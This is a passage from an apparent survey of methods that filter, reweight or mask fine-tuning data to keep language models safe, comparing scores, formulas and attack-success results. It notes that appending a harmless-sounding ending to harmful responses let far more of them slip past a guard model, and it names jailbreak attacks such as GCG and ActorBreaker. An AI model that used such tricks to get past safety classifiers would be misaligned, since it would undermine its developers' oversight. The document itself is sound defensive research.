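However, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives some evidence for text-based scores. One of its baselines ranked benign examples with a reward model trained to score harm. Across three models and two datasets, training on the highest-risk group gave an ASR 44 points higher on average than training on the lowest-risk group. This gap was larger than any other baseline's and close to the 50 points of the paper's own method. The ASRs for the groups in between usually didn't follow the risk ranking. A graded harm score may pick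 up hints in the text that a yes-or-no filter discards.

### Filters that use a model's activations

A model's internal activations carry information that a classifier's verdict leaves out. In an early filter of this kind, SAFT, Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, started from an unlabelled mix of harmless and harmful examples. The method represents each example as a vector $z_i$, subtracts the average vector, and finds the $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the dataset varies most. The risk score is

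$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle z_i, v_j \rangle^2$$

Examples far from the average along these directions score high, and SAFT removes those above a threshold. The team used 100 labelled examples to set the threshold and $k$.

The formula doesn't measure harm, so it works only if harmful examples are an unusual minority. If harmless and harmful examples each form one tight cluster, the average lies closer to the larger cluster. Harmful examples then score $((1-\lambda)/\lambda)^2$ times as high as harmless ones, where $\lambda$ is the harmful share of the data. This ratio is 9 when a quarter of the data is harmful but only 1 when half of it is. In a mostly unsafe pool, like the chosen responses of PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe responses would be the outliers, and SAFT could remove those instead.

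Choi and colleagues tested their filter, SAFT, on mixtures with 10% to 30% harmful data. At 25%, SAFT lowered the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 39.9% to 28.8%. Removing the same number of examples at random gave 37.9%, and removing the examples that the model identified as harmful when asked gave 40.6%. At 30%, removing every example labelled harmful in the dataset left 32.0% of responses harmful, compared with 29.6% for SAFT, so better detection of labelled harm would not have made the model much safer in this experiment.

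Newer filters use labelled references to find a direction that does concern harm. Zhang and colleagues' DataShield starts from 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. At one layer of the network, it subtracts the average representation of the refusals from that of the compliant answers, which gives a compliance direction $v$. A separation test picks the layer. The risk score of an ordinary training example is

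$$\text{CSS}_i = \big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat y_i)\big)\cdot v$$

where $y_i$ is the response in the dataset, $\hat y_i$ is the model's own response, and $h$ averages the representation over the response. If the dataset's response has a value of 1.4 along $v$ and the model's own has 0.9, the shift is 0.5. DataRx makes nearly the same comparison for the opposite purpose: it looks for safety examples that refuse more firmly than the model does, whereas this score finds task examples that comply more readily.

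Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the method uses the representation of the prompt's last token in place of $h(x_i, \hat y_i)$. Scoring then needs no text generation or gradients.

Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 11.0% before fine-tuning, 61.8% after fine-tuning without the filter, and 32.5% with it. When the training data was Dolly, the filter lowered the rate from 80.5% to 47.0%. In both cases, it prevented roughly half of the increase from fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a run with a random 20% removed, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data.

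Training the same model on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples lowered its ASR to 0.8%, well below its starting point. Low-scoring responses comply less than the model would, so part of this drop could come from over-refusal.

### Several models, or a whole distribution

A score from one model may not suit another. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, a different method with the same name, combined three source models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each one reads a set of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. For each kind of answer, the method finds the main directions of the model's representations and collects them in a matrix $U$. The share of a new example's representation $h$ that lies in the space spanned by those directions is

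$$\phi(h, U) = \frac{\lVert U U^\top h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

and the risk score is the average over the $K$ source models of the unsafe share minus the safe share:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\phi\big(h_i^{(k)}, U_{\text{unsafe}}^{(k)}\big) - \phi\big(h_i^{(k)}, U_{\text{safe}}^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

If the unsafe directions capture 55% of an example in one model and the safe ones 35%, that model contributes 0.20 to the average. Using several directions helps account for kinds of harm that a single direction like $v$ may miss. Averaging over models makes the score depend less on what any one model misses.

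*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) scores the dataset as a whole. Its method, SOT, uses optimal transport (OT), the same effort-based comparison of distributions that DUCL uses to rank examples. The cost of moving weight between two examples is the cosine distance between their representations in a safe model. SOT then looks for the weights $w$ that solve

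$$\min_{w}\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(P_w, Q) - \lambda\,\text{OT}(P_w, M)$$

where $P_w$ is the weighted task data, $Q$ a few dozen checked examples from the same task, and $M$ a public set of harmful examples. The first term pulls the data towards the safe set and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. Because every example in $Q$ must receive an equal share of the weight, the pull also favours data that covers the whole safe set. A score computed for one example at a time has no such effect.

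After solving for the weights, SOT keeps the top $K$ examples and trains on them with new weights proportional to $\exp(w_i)$. Under the printed formula, the new weights seem to be nearly equal, which makes SOT close to a hard cut-off. The original weights add up to 1 over the whole dataset, so with 10,000 examples a typical weight is 0.0001. An example with ten times that weight would get a new weight less than 0.1% larger than a typical example's.

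Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on four models that had not been used to score the examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Filter | Phi-3-medium | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 24.2% |
| Random removal | 59.1% | 29.5% | 41.8% | 22.1% |
| Optimal transport | 25.1% | 17.5% | 21.6% | 12.5% |
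| Consensus of three models | 17.2% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 8.8% |

The consensus filter cut the attack success rate by about two thirds on all four models, and their scores on an ordinary instruction test fell by at most half a point. Removing examples at random barely helped, so having less data can't explain these results.

### Comparing gradients

Activation filters use the training data as the model represents it, but they don't calculate how training would change the model. Gradients give a direct estimate. If $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, one training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,g(z)$. The loss on a harmful reference answer $a$ then changes by approximately

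$$\Delta \ell(a) \approx -\eta\,\langle g(z), g(a)\rangle$$

When the inner product is positive, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues, who found benign examples that damage safety as much as harmful ones, subtract the inner product with safe answers:

$$r(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

$g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients over small reference sets. The calculation uses only the first ten tokens of each response. An example with inner products of 0.30 and 0.10 has a risk of 0.20.

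A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has trainable parameters, which makes this expensive for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues' method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses it. For each layer, a random projection shrinks the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, and the method keeps only the closest approximation of the form $u v^\top$, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is then a sum over layers:

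$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell(z)^\top u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)^\top v_\ell(z')\big)$$

Using only the last four blocks of the network cut the time by a further 92%. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The team scored the examples by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. The table shows the success rate of GCG attacks on models trained on the remaining data.

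| Examples removed | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% rated worst by a judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The new filter did best on every model. The paper's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen. Success rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches its goal through several innocent-looking questions, fell by only 3 to 7 points and stayed above 36%.

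The filter also removed safety training data, including 39% of the WildJailbreak examples and 41% of the WildGuardMix examples. One of the removed responses was a plain refusal. SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe responses, so its score may reflect a dangerous topic even when the response is safe. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers on the same prompts, as He and colleagues do, should correct for this. Their score did worse overall, but it also differs from SimpleLoRIF in other ways, so adding the subtraction to SimpleLoRIF may still be worth trying.

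### Risk from parameter movement

A gradient at a reference answer describes only the first step towards harmful behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compares each example with the result of a whole training run. The team first trained one copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and another on safety preferences. Subtracting the original parameters from the trained ones gave a danger direction and a safety direction. The method, SQSD, then calculates the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single step on example $z$ would make to each trained weight matrix $m$, and scores the example as

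$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

where $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length 1. Dividing by the size of the update is important, because short responses otherwise tend to get high scores whether or not they are harmful.

The motivation was that, during fine-tuning on benign data, the parameters drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety one. In Qwen3-8B, safety fell slowly at first and then collapsed, even though the drift was slowing down. The model seems to tolerate some drift before it becomes unsafe, so the same risky example could do more damage late in training than early.

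To test the score, the team sorted benign examples into five groups of 1,000 by risk and trained a separate model on each. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.3% for the riskiest group, then 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% as risk decreased. ASR fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 settings, while the baselines rarely produced this pattern.

Two things weaken this result as evidence for a gate. The team trained on the ranked groups but did not remove the riskiest examples from a dataset and train on the rest. They also had to pick a checkpoint for computing the scores, and they sometimes passed over the one indicated by their sensitivity measure because its scores did not predict safety consistently. A developer who doesn't yet know how the trained models will behave can't choose that way. The method also needs a safety run, a harmful run and a pilot run on benign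 data before it can score anything, although the resulting scores can be reused.

### Learning the gate with SEAL

SEAL goes further and learns the weights by simulating the training run itself. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set up a nested problem much like Pharmacist's, except that the weights apply to the customer's data instead of the safety data:

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_w), \qquad \theta_w = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

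Here $w_i$ is the training weight of task example $i$, the weights add up to 1, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the average loss on a set of safe examples. A model trained on the weighted task data should therefore still fit the safe examples. To find the weights, the full algorithm trains two models at the same time, $\theta$ on the safe examples and the weighted task data, and $\hat\theta$ on the task data alone. If example $i$ has a much higher loss under $\theta$ than under $\hat\theta$, it conflicts with the safe data, and the algorithm lowers its weight.

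A burglary guide with a loss of 2.5 under $\theta$ and 1.5 under $\hat\theta$ would be penalised for the gap of 1.0. A difficult mathematical proof with a loss of 2.5 under both models would not be penalised, because it has no gap. To save memory, however, the main experiments dropped $\hat\theta$ and used the loss under $\theta$ alone, which penalises the guide and the proof equally. This version is partly a difficulty score in reverse, since it removes examples that a safety-trained model predicts poorly.

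Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on a mix of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, keeping 80% of the mix for training. GPT-4 compared the answers of each trained Llama-3-8B model with those of a model trained on all the examples. On harmful prompts, it preferred the SEAL model's answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for random selection. Adding a small number of safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues recommend, raised SEAL's rate to 77.3%, so a gate and extra safety data can work well together.

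These conditions favoured SEAL, because the share of data it removed almost exactly matched the share that was potentially unsafe. When the team kept only 20% of the data for another model, Merlinite-7B, random selection improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by 14.2 to 14.5. On a benign dataset, SEAL's win rate on harmful prompts was 52.6%, against 53.5% for random selection. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on all the data, though developers can reuse the result.

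Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, identify a weakness in the loss of ScaleBiO, a closely related method. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which learning from the safe data lowers the loss on example $i$, and let $p_i$ be the example's share of the total weight. ScaleBiO chooses weights that minimise $-\sum_i p_i \Delta_i$. An example then gains weight only if

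$$\Delta_i > \sum_j p_j \Delta_j$$

An example gains weight only if its value is above the current weighted average, which rises as the best examples gain weight. Suppose three examples have values of 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights, the average is 2, so the middle example keeps its weight. Once the weights shift to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 2.5 and the middle example loses weight too. Eventually nearly all the weight goes to a single example, and the scores of good and bad examples become almost indistinguishable.

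Their remedy, TESS, trains a small network to predict each $\Delta_i$ directly, so one example's target doesn't depend on the others. On a mixture of mathematics problems and unsafe examples, it separated the two with 98% accuracy, even on new data. The accuracy of a network trained with ScaleBiO's loss rose at first, then fell to about 60%. Du and colleagues also found that ScaleBiO's loss keeps favouring easy cues. When they planted a strong cue in the training data and reversed it in new data, the ScaleBiO network's accuracy fell to 32%, compared with 85% for TESS.

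The analysis concerns ScaleBiO's loss with fixed reference models, so it applies to SEAL only indirectly. SEAL's weights also sum to a fixed total, so a similar problem is plausible. Du and colleagues also tested SEAL. They fine-tuned three chat models on the 1,000 benign examples that each method ranked as most harmful, so a higher ASR means better detection. Average ASR was 29.3% for random examples, 35.3% for SEAL, 42.6% for He and colleagues' score and 53.6% for TESS.

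Zhang and colleagues' comparison with SEAL is less trustworthy. In 16 of 18 cases, they report identical attack success rates for the examples SEAL ranked riskiest and those it ranked safest, which looks like a copying error.

### Text or predicted effect

The gates form a range from scores based on the text alone to scores based on simulated training.

| Gate | What the score depends on | Reference data | Main cost |
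|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | The text | None | One classifier pass per example |
| SAFT | The text as one model represents it | 100 labelled examples | One pass per example |
| Compliance direction | How far the response departs from the model's own tendency | 100 harmful prompts with both kinds of answer | One pass per example |
| Consensus of models | The text as three models represent it | Safe and unsafe answers to harmful prompts | One pass per example and model |
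| Optimal transport | The text's place among safe and harmful data | A small safe set and a harmful set | One pass per example, then optimisation |
| Gradient comparison | The predicted effect of one step | Unsafe answers, sometimes safe ones | A gradient per example |
| Parameter movement | One step compared with whole training runs | Safety preferences and harmful examples | Several training runs, then a gradient per example |
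| SEAL | The result of simulated training | A large safe dataset | 14 to 20 hours in the original tests |

Risk scores from one model can be useful for another. Reddy and colleagues' small Qwen model produced scores that helped Llama and Olmo models, and Wu and colleagues' filter worked on four models it had never used. Much of the risk therefore seems to be common to current chat models rather than specific to each one, so a developer can often score data with a small model.

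Scores from one model don't always transfer well to another, though. In the SQSD experiments, Qwen had an ASR of 1.6% after training on the group that Llama's scores ranked least risky, as good as with Qwen's own scores. In the other direction, Llama had an ASR of 28.0% after training on the group that Qwen's scores ranked least risky, compared with 0.4% to 13.8% when Llama's own scores were used. A developer who uses another model's scores should still test the model that will be released.

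Gradient comparison beat a language-model judge on Tulu 3, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, the consensus filter, which doesn't calculate a training step, clearly beat He and colleagues' gradient score. On Phi-3-medium, for example, the attack success rate was 17.2% with the consensus filter and 37.1% with the gradient score. Predicting effects may therefore not always be better than representing the text well. The choice of reference data and the quality of the representation may matter as much as the type of signal.

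### Combining a gate with a curriculum

Researchers have mostly tested these gates separately from the difficulty or reward curricula. Kumar and colleagues combined a curriculum with a simple gate, a filter for badly labelled pairs. But every method in their main comparison used the same filtered pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed or whether it changed how much the ordering helped.

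The risk and difficulty scores may also be correlated. The compliance score, like many difficulty scores, is high when a response departs from what the model would say. A gate based on the compliance score could therefore remove many of the hardest examples, including harmless ones, and leave little variation in difficulty for the curriculum to use. A developer could check for this by measuring the correlation before choosing a threshold.

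SQSD scores also depend heavily on the checkpoint used to compute them. With a checkpoint at which safety was less sensitive to parameter changes, the ASR for the group ranked riskiest fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, so the ranking had missed many of the most damaging examples. A curriculum changes the model from stage to stage, so risk scores computed once at the start may be out of date by the time the hard examples arrive. This is a reason to update the gate during training.

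## Gates that act during training or on part of an example

A gate that scores each example once and then keeps or drops it whole has two weaknesses. First, its scores go out of date as the model changes. Training on a recipe may move the model in the same direction as training on a refusal at first, but in the opposite direction a thousand steps later. Second, a response can mix useful and harmful passages, so dropping it wastes the useful ones and keeping it teaches the model the harmful ones.

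Some researchers therefore rescore examples while the model trains. Others score the parts of a response separately.

### Filtering high-gradient examples

The method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* looks only at how hard an example pulls on the model. It measures the length of the example's gradient at the current parameters $\theta$:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta) \rVert$$

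For each batch, the algorithm drops the examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. It then computes $G_i$ for the rest and trains the model on those whose $G_i$ is closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch. In a batch of 32, about 22 examples pass the loss check and the model trains on 6 of them.

The team fine-tuned three chat models on four ordinary tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages.

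| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Lowest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on the lowest-gradient examples kept the models safest, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate-gradient examples. Compared with training on all the data, using moderate-gradient examples gave about the same task scores on Llama and higher scores on the two Qwen models.

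The team explains the result with an idea from Ji and colleagues, who argue that models are elastic. A model sees far more pretraining text than safety data, so further training tends to return it towards its pretrained behaviour. On this account, a large gradient means that the chat model's prediction is far from the target, often because safety training had moved the model away from its pretrained behaviour, and training on that example reverses the change.

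Some of the evidence fits this explanation, because high-gradient examples left Llama closer to its pretrained state than moderate-gradient ones did. The team measured this with KL divergence, which is larger the more two models' output probabilities differ. After training on high-gradient examples, Llama's divergence was 0.51 from the pretrained model and 0.14 from the original chat model. After training on moderate-gradient examples, the figures were 0.68 and 0.06, respectively. But if the explanation is right, the high-gradient examples' gradients should also point towards the pretrained parameters, and they barely do. In one component of Llama's last layer, the correlation between a gradient's length and how closely it pointed in that direction was 0.18. Over the whole layer, it was about zero.

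Response length may explain much of the effect. Among the 10,000 Dolly examples the team examined, high-gradient responses averaged 11.5 tokens, moderate-gradient ones 54.6 and low-gradient ones 201.7. Many of the short responses were classifications or brief factual answers, where a chat model would have written a paragraph. The "pretrained behaviour" that returns could therefore be mostly a habit of answering briefly and immediately, which leaves little room for a refusal. The gradient filter depends on this bias towards short responses, which SQSD corrects for.

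The team also tried gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update but keeps every example. This lowered ASR on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, and the team concludes that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. The result is weak evidence on its own, because the AdamW optimiser already rescales updates, so a cap has less effect than one might expect.

This gate needs no safety data, but because it doesn't measure harm, its use is limited to models that are already safe. In a run meant to teach refusals, a safe response to a request that the model usually answers would have a large gradient, so the gate would discard it.

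It isn't clear how much the rescoring itself contributes, because the team did not compare fixed and updated scores on the same sequence of tasks. A fixed score also helped in a separate test on Dolly alone, where the team computed the gradients once, before training. Moderate-gradient examples gave Qwen2.5 an ASR of 5.8%, compared with 12.7% for random ones.

### Refreshing the safety references

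Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, did make that kind of comparison. (They are a different team from the one behind Beacon.) Their method, DualSelect, uses a pool of harmful prompts with safe responses, which they call references. It looks for the references that the current task data threatens most, then for the task examples that threaten those references least. As a single objective, this is

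$$\min_{w}\,\max_{p}\;\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_j p_j\,\ell^{\text{ref}}_j \;-\; \mu \cos\!\big(g_{\text{task}}(w),\, g_{\text{ref}}(p)\big)$$

where $w_i$ and $p_j$ are 1 for selected task examples and references and 0 for the rest. $\ell_i$ and $\ell^{\text{ref}}_j$ are their losses, and $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the average gradients of the selected examples. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance.

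Trying every combination is impossible, so the algorithm holds one side fixed while it scores the other:

$$a_j = \ell^{\text{ref}}_j - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos\!\big(g^{\text{ref}}_j,\, g_{\text{task}}\big), \qquad b_i = \ell_i - \mu\cos\!\big(g_i,\, g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At the start of each epoch (one pass through the task data), it keeps the 10% of references with the highest $a_j$. Within each batch, it then keeps task examples in order of increasing $b_i$ until they make up 90% of the response tokens.

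If both constants are 1, a refusal to help with burglary that has a loss of 1.2 and a cosine of −0.3 with the task gradient scores 1.5. A refusal to help with fraud has a higher loss, 1.4, but a cosine of +0.2, so it scores 1.2. The burglary refusal ranks higher because its gradient conflicts with the task gradient. Of two task examples, one has a loss of 0.9 and a cosine of +0.4 with the selected references, and the other has a loss of 0.7 and a cosine of −0.2. They score 0.5 and 0.9, so the algorithm would drop the second one first, even though its loss is lower.

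DualSelect also adds a correction to the update, making it $g_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{ref}}$ with $\rho = 0.2$. If the two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.1, the task gradient alone would slightly raise the loss on the references. The correction makes the update's inner product with $g_{\text{ref}}$ equal to $-0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1$, so the step lowers that loss instead. At a cosine of −0.3, the correction would be too small to prevent the increase.

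The main result is a gain in win rate of at least 5.10 points over the strongest earlier method on each of three models. To measure the win rate, a judge compares the model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, and 50% means no difference. The score is the average over two safety tests, HH and HEx-PHI, after training on RedOrca, the mix of ordinary and potentially unsafe examples that the SEAL team used. When the models were fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics instead, the smallest lead was 3.30 points.

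DualSelect's lead on RedOrca comes from the HH test. On HEx-PHI, one of the older methods was slightly ahead on every model. The HH test and DualSelect's references both come from Anthropic's HH data, though with different prompts, so the references may suit that test unusually well. The mathematics results are more reassuring, since DualSelect led on both tests. On RedOrca, it lowered Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 52.8% to 15.8%, while false refusals rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%.

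To isolate the references, Chen and colleagues kept the task examples fixed and varied only how they chose the references:

| References | When chosen | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Once | 80.8% |
| Random | Refreshed | 81.7% |
| High loss and conflict with the task data | Once | 84.5% |
| High loss and conflict with the task data | Refreshed | 88.0% |

Refreshing the choice added 3.5 points when the score was informative and about one point when the choice was random. This is fairly direct evidence that a fixed choice goes out of date. Refreshing more than once per epoch gave no further gain and raised training time from 1.34 to 1.82 times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

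Only part of DualSelect is a gate, though. It also has a correction term that trains the model on safe responses at every step, much as replay does. Removing this term lowered the safety win rate from 88.0% to 82.4%.

### Keeping the selected mix close to the pool

A selection method can also watch the mix of behaviours as it builds the training set. Zeng and colleagues, whose audit found that selection shifts refusal rates and answer length, propose a penalty on such shifts. Their Alignment-Aware Selection looks for a set $S$ of at most $B$ examples that maximises

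$$\sum_{i \in S} s(x_i) + \lambda\, c(S) - \kappa\,\lVert \bar a(S) - \bar a(P) \rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is an ordinary usefulness score, such as quality, and $c$ rewards coverage. The vector $\bar a(S)$ lists the share of selected examples with each of several labelled properties, such as being a refusal, being long or agreeing with the user's premise. $\bar a(P)$ is the same list for the whole pool, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The labels come from simple rules, a small classifier and a language-model judge.

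The method builds the set greedily. At each step, it adds the example with the largest value of

$$s(x) + \lambda\,\Delta c(x) - 2\kappa\,\langle \bar a(S) - \bar a(P),\, a(x) \rangle$$

where $\Delta c(x)$ is the coverage that the example would add and $a(x)$ lists its own properties.

If refusal is the only label counted, and refusals make up 10% of the pool but 20% of the set so far, then with $\kappa = 1$ each further refusal has its usefulness score reduced by $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. A refusal that scored 0.75 drops to 0.55, so an ordinary answer that scored 0.60 is added before it. If the share of refusals in the set later falls below 10%, refusals get a bonus instead.

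The greedy rule is much stricter than the objective. Adding one example to a set of $n$ moves the set's averages by only about $1/n$, but the rule as printed omits this factor. With thousands of examples selected, the rule and the objective could favour quite different sets unless $\kappa$ is rescaled.

In experiments that selected a tenth of the pool, adding the penalty to quality-based selection lowered the task score from 71.6 to 71.4, which is less than the spread between random seeds. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, and the average answer shrank from 207 to 190 tokens. However, refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 85.1% to 81.9%. Random selection gave 81.2%, so the penalty removed most of the gain in harmful-request refusals from quality-based selection.

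The penalty favours selections that match the pool, so if the pool teaches harm, the selected set will too. Kumar and colleagues' judge labelled most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. If the labels included unsafe compliance, the penalty for that dataset would be smallest when the selection was as unsafe as the pool, and the greedy rule would mark down safe responses once their share exceeded the pool's. With benign data, the labels might not capture the risk at all. A developer could replace $\bar a(P)$ with a target mix, but would then have to decide how often the responses in a good training set should refuse, agree or hedge.

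### Masking tokens

None of these methods helps when only part of a response is unsafe. The table shows an invented answer to a request for a lentil soup recipe. The last column gives each segment a made-up score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), to illustrate a method described later that weights segments.

| Sentence | With a mask | Safety of the answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fry an onion, a carrot and some celery until soft. | Trained on | 0.98 |
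| Add the lentils and stock and simmer for 25 minutes. | Trained on | 0.98 |
| If a guest mentions a celery allergy, say there is none in it. | Masked | 0.15 |
| Season with salt and lemon juice. | Trained on | 0.40 |

A gate that keeps or rejects whole examples either discards a good recipe or trains the model on the lie about the celery. A mask removes only the third sentence, which contains the lie, from the supervised loss. But the masked sentence stays in the input, so the model still learns to write the fourth sentence after reading the third.

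Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, looked for the training tokens that make a model less safe. They compared a fine-tuned model with its safe original and with a deliberately unsafe copy. The fine-tuned model had shifted towards the unsafe copy most strongly in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would normally begin, but it had also shifted at later tokens, sometimes at innocuous words. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but worse at its task.

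Their method, TOSS, scores each token with two reference models. One trains on harmful responses and the other on good examples of the task. The score of token $y_t$ is

$$S(y_t) = \log P_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 0.20 under the harmful model and 0.02 under the task model scores $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the harmful model and 0.6 under the task model scores −0.7. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%, so a harmful response may lose most of its tokens while a recipe may lose none. Masking 10% of each response instead protected safety much less well.

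An extended version, TOSS-Pro, first improves the harmful reference model. It repeatedly adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful training data and retrains the reference model. The table gives win rates against ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-3-8B on RedOrca.

| Method | Safety, HH | Safety, HEx-PHI | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
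| TOSS-Pro, two rounds | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS beat SEAL, which drops whole examples, on both the task and safety. A version of TOSS that averaged the token scores and dropped whole examples also did substantially worse than the original, so selecting individual tokens seems to matter in itself.

The test favored TOSS because its harmful reference model was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data, which also supplied the harmful part of RedOrca. With a benign dataset that included examples known to damage safety, TOSS's advantage over SEAL nearly disappeared on HEx-PHI (55.8% against 55.6%), but it was larger on HH (57.6% against 51.8%).

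The result also depends on the reference model. When Li and colleagues trained it on 500 harmful examples instead of 1,300, the HEx-PHI win rate for Llama-2-7B fell from about 69% to 43.8%, lower than with no gate. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised it to 73.9%. This presumably works only if the customer's data contains enough harmful responses to learn from.

### Weighting segments by a guard model's judgement

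Masking counts each token either fully or not at all. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use a sliding weight from a guard model, a classifier that developers normally use to filter whole responses.

They first showed how easily a whole-response filter fails. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on PureBad, a dataset of only harmful responses, after a guard model had removed everything it flagged. The guard missed 3% of the responses, and the fine-tuned model scored 79.2% for safety on AdvBench. When they added the same harmless-sounding ending to every response, the guard missed 34% and the safety score fell to 14.8%.

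The remedy is to run the guard on the unfinished response, again and again as it grows. After each segment $k$, the guard's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" give a safety score for everything up to that point:

$$V_k = \sigma\big(\text{logit}_{\text{safe}} - \text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The loss for each token in the segment is then

$$V_k\,\ell_{\text{SFT}} + (1 - V_k)\,\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

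The model learns to copy the token as usual when $V_k$ is near 1, and to keep the predictions of the original safe model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when $V_k$ is near 0. In the soup recipe, the sentence about the celery would have a weight of 0.15 for copying and $0.85\lambda$ for staying close to the original model. A mask would apply no loss to that sentence, so training on the other sentences could still shift the model's behaviour there.

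A reassuring ending can no longer raise the scores of the harmful segments before it, because the guard has already scored them without it. However, the same design lowers the scores of good text that follows bad text. The recipe's last sentence, on seasoning, scores only 0.40 because the guard scores it together with the lie before it.

Peng and colleagues report these results for the worst case, in which all the training data is harmful. Deep Token, an earlier method, restrains changes to the first five tokens.

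| Training | Safety on AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.2 |
| Guard removes whole examples | 79.2% | 47.3 |
| Deep Token | 51.5% | 46.5 |
| Weighted segments | 89.4% | 47.3 |

These figures show that the weighting limits the damage when the guard misses harmful responses. They provide little evidence on whether it preserves the useful parts of mixed responses, because PureBad has hardly any useful content.

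Peng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much more harmful the trained model can be than the original. The bound depends on the guard's errors and the length of the segments, so the guarantee weakens as the guard makes more errors. A guard that detects no risk in benign data would give that data nearly full weight.

### What each gate needs and costs

| Gate | What it needs | Compute | What it preserves |
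|---|---|---|---|
| High-gradient filtering | Task data only | 1.5 times ordinary fine-tuning | Task examples close to the model's usual style |
| DualSelect | Harmful prompts with safe responses | 1.34 times | Task examples that agree with the safe responses |
| Alignment-Aware Selection | Labels for refusal, length and other properties | Labelling, then a small calculation per candidate | The pool's mix of behaviours, good or bad |
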